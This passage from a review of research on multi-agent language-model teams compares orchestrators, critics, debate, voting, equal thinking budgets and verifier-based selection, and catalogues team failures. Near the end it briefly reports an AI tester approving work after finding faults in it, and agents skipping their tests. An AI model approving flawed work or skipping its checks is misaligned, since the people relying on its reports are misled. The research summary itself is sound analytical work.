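It is also odd that independent agents have the highest amplification value, since they never communicate and the paper counts no coordination failures among them. In the fitted equation, amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success. The ranking may be informative, but the values don't show that unchecked agents make 17 times as many mistakes.

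In the same study, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in the arrangements where agents or an orchestrator checked the work, and rose by 4.6% among independent agents. This suggests that checking helps, though the arrangements with checking also took more turns.

### Directing and checking in one orchestrator

In the centralized team, one orchestrator both directs and criticises the other agents. It assigns their work, follows their progress, compares their findings and combines them. Any of these tasks could be the reason when the centralized team beats independent agents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of directing from that of criticising.

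Centralized teams overlooked previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Either a good division of the work or a careful check at the end could prevent such omissions, so these figures don't show which of them accounts for the difference.

In decentralized teams, agents criticise one another and nobody directs them. These teams succeeded 47.7% of the time overall, compared with 46.3% for centralized teams, so mutual criticism did about as well as direction and checking together. To separate the effects of directing and checking, researchers could test an orchestrator that assigns the work but passes on the results unread, and a critic that reviews independent agents' work without directing them.

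Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the orchestrator and its workers separately. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by 2 points with OpenAI's models and 5 points with both Anthropic's and Google's. Differences this small on 100 tasks could be due to chance, but they don't support spending most of the money on the orchestrator. Cursor, however, saved money by using strong planners and cheap workers.

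### Debate against voting

Yilun Du and colleagues popularised debate between instances in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which reported gains over a single model. In 2024, *Should We Be Going MAD?*, by Smit and colleagues, found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, which takes a vote over several independent answers. The success of debate also depended heavily on settings such as how it was organised.

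A comparison by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examines, isolates the effect of discussion unusually well. Five agents answer a question separately and then debate it. The debate's result is compared with a vote over their initial answers, so both methods start from the same answers, and the vote takes less computation. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. Having five answers to vote on gained 7.6 points over a single answer (calculated before rounding), but discussing them lost about two fifths of that, which left debate with a gain of 4.5 points.

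Discussion can lower accuracy because agents with the right answer may adopt another agent's wrong one. The break-even formula from the first section also applies here, with the other agents acting as the critic.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined eight other studies. In three of them, including the one by Smit and colleagues, debate systems beat repeated sampling in only 17 to 21% of comparisons. Across the studies that reported both baselines, teams of various kinds beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the teams were compared with repeated sampling instead. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

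The choice of studies probably makes teams look worse than they are, since six of the nine were sceptical tests of claims about teams. Developers of new methods may instead overstate how well teams perform. A method by Ke and colleagues scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 250 questions from the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro. The debate was right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 answers was right 58.1% of the time and used fewer tokens, 13,982 per question. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so agreement after a debate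 is a poor sign that the answer is right.

In another test, the harness replaced each message from another debater with an answer to a different question. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, so what the other debaters said hardly mattered. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may come from asking the model to try again.

### Agents that each hold part of the evidence

Debate should help most when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 puzzles in which five agents chose among four candidates. All the agents saw facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. They could find the answer by sharing what they knew.

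Agents that each had only part of the evidence solved 18.2% of the puzzles by debating, which was below the 25% expected from guessing. Agents with the same partial evidence that voted instead solved 1.0%, with nearly the same number of tokens. All the debating agents shared all their private facts in only 6% of puzzles. A single instance given all the facts at once solved 92.5% and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604.

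This model is small, and instances of a stronger one would probably share evidence with each other better. The result still supports Yan's argument at Cognition that splitting the context makes a team fragile. If all the evidence fits into one context, a developer should try a single instance first.

### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one instance with five kinds of team, all given the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked facts, such as identifying a person from a place and then finding a date connected with that person. The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and passes each worker's result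 to the next worker. In the team with parallel roles, two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic work separately.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single instance | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
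| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The single instance had the highest average at every thinking-token limit except the lowest, which left too few tokens for useful reasoning. At limits of 5,000 tokens or more, it led debate by less than one point. It also tended to use fewer tokens than the limit allowed, so comparing the two at equal limits understates how well it did. Debate sometimes did better than the plain single instance, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark.

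Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C everything the single instance can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single instance that uses its context perfectly therefore never does worse than a team that works from messages.

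The theorem is correct, but it has limited force in practice. A model's written reasoning also comes from the question, so it adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet it helps because real models don't use their context perfectly. Communication between agents may help in the same way. The theorem also doesn't settle the comparison when agents search the web, because they bring in information that wasn't in the original context. The experiment didn't test teams with tools.

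If the argument is right, teams should catch up when a single instance can't use its context well. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. The single instance was ahead with 30% of the words replaced, but the sequential team was clearly better with 70% replaced. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single instance stayed ahead throughout. A context full of misleading material might therefore justify using a team, but length alone does not.

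### A critic that picks the best attempt

Single instances and teams often get different questions right. Of 1,175 of the harder questions from Tran and Kiela, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 correctly alone and 337 correctly as a sequential team, and at least one of the two was right on 461. A critic that always recognised the better answer would have raised accuracy from the single instance's 33% to 39%.

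Voting works only when correct answers match, but a critic of this kind can also be used when they differ. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compares several complete attempts at a task and selects the best, without giving feedback for a revision. Selecting well could improve results a lot on Terminal-Bench V2, where 98.9% of the tasks had at least one successful attempt among all the agents on the public leaderboard.

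An ordinary model judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, and in these tests 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a score of 14 and 40% to 15, the attempt receives 14.4. When the judge compared a successful attempt with a failed one, this method with a 20-point scale raised the share of correct choices from 73.1% to 77.5%.

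The judge's instructions also mattered somewhat. With a single criterion, the judge chose correctly 75.2 to 76.4% of the time, depending on the criterion, and with all three it chose correctly 78.3% of the time. The full method solved 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 and 78.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. These figures don't show whether selecting among attempts is better than having a team work on a single attempt, because the two methods didn't have the same budget.

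### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines records of teams at work and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate verification. Cohen's kappa for agreement on the classification was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the categories are clear enough for different people to apply consistently.

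The cases in earlier sections include failures from all three groups. Anthropic's lead agent gave tasks that were too vague, Cash and Claudius bought the same item, and Rajasekaran's first tester approved work after finding faults in it. A single agent can also misunderstand a task or skip its tests, so a catalogue of team failures can't show that teams fail more often than single agents.

Kim and colleagues built on this classification and also counted errors in single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The hybrid teams' extra communication channels seem to have created more confusion than they resolved.

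### What researchers have varied

Experimenters have mostly varied the features of a harness that are easiest to change. The table lists the main features they varied and includes experiments from earlier sections.

| Feature | Controlled experiments | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela | Directing and criticising as separate roles |
| Model | Kim and colleagues; Xiang and colleagues for code review | Larger teams of models released in 2026 |
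| Budget | Tran and Kiela, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Equal money or equal time, especially with tools |
| Number of agents | Kim and colleagues, up to nine | Groups of hundreds, such as Cursor's |
| Content of messages | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi; Kim, Khalifa and colleagues for writing | Strong models working with tools |
| Critic's instructions | Bohnet and colleagues for plans, Kwok and colleagues for selecting attempts | Critics inside working teams |
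| What the critic may see | Song and Khullar and colleagues for code | Plans, proofs and business decisions |
| Length of deployment | No controlled comparison among the works discussed here | Effects that build up over weeks or months |

The critic's instructions deserve more attention because they mattered so much for Bohnet's plan critic. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts in every condition and did not tune them for each model. This makes their comparison cleaner, but a team with a well-instructed critic might do better than the teams they tested.

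Long deployments are the largest gap in the evidence. The single agents in that study took about seven turns per task, but some of the problems at Anthropic's shop appeared only after many messages.
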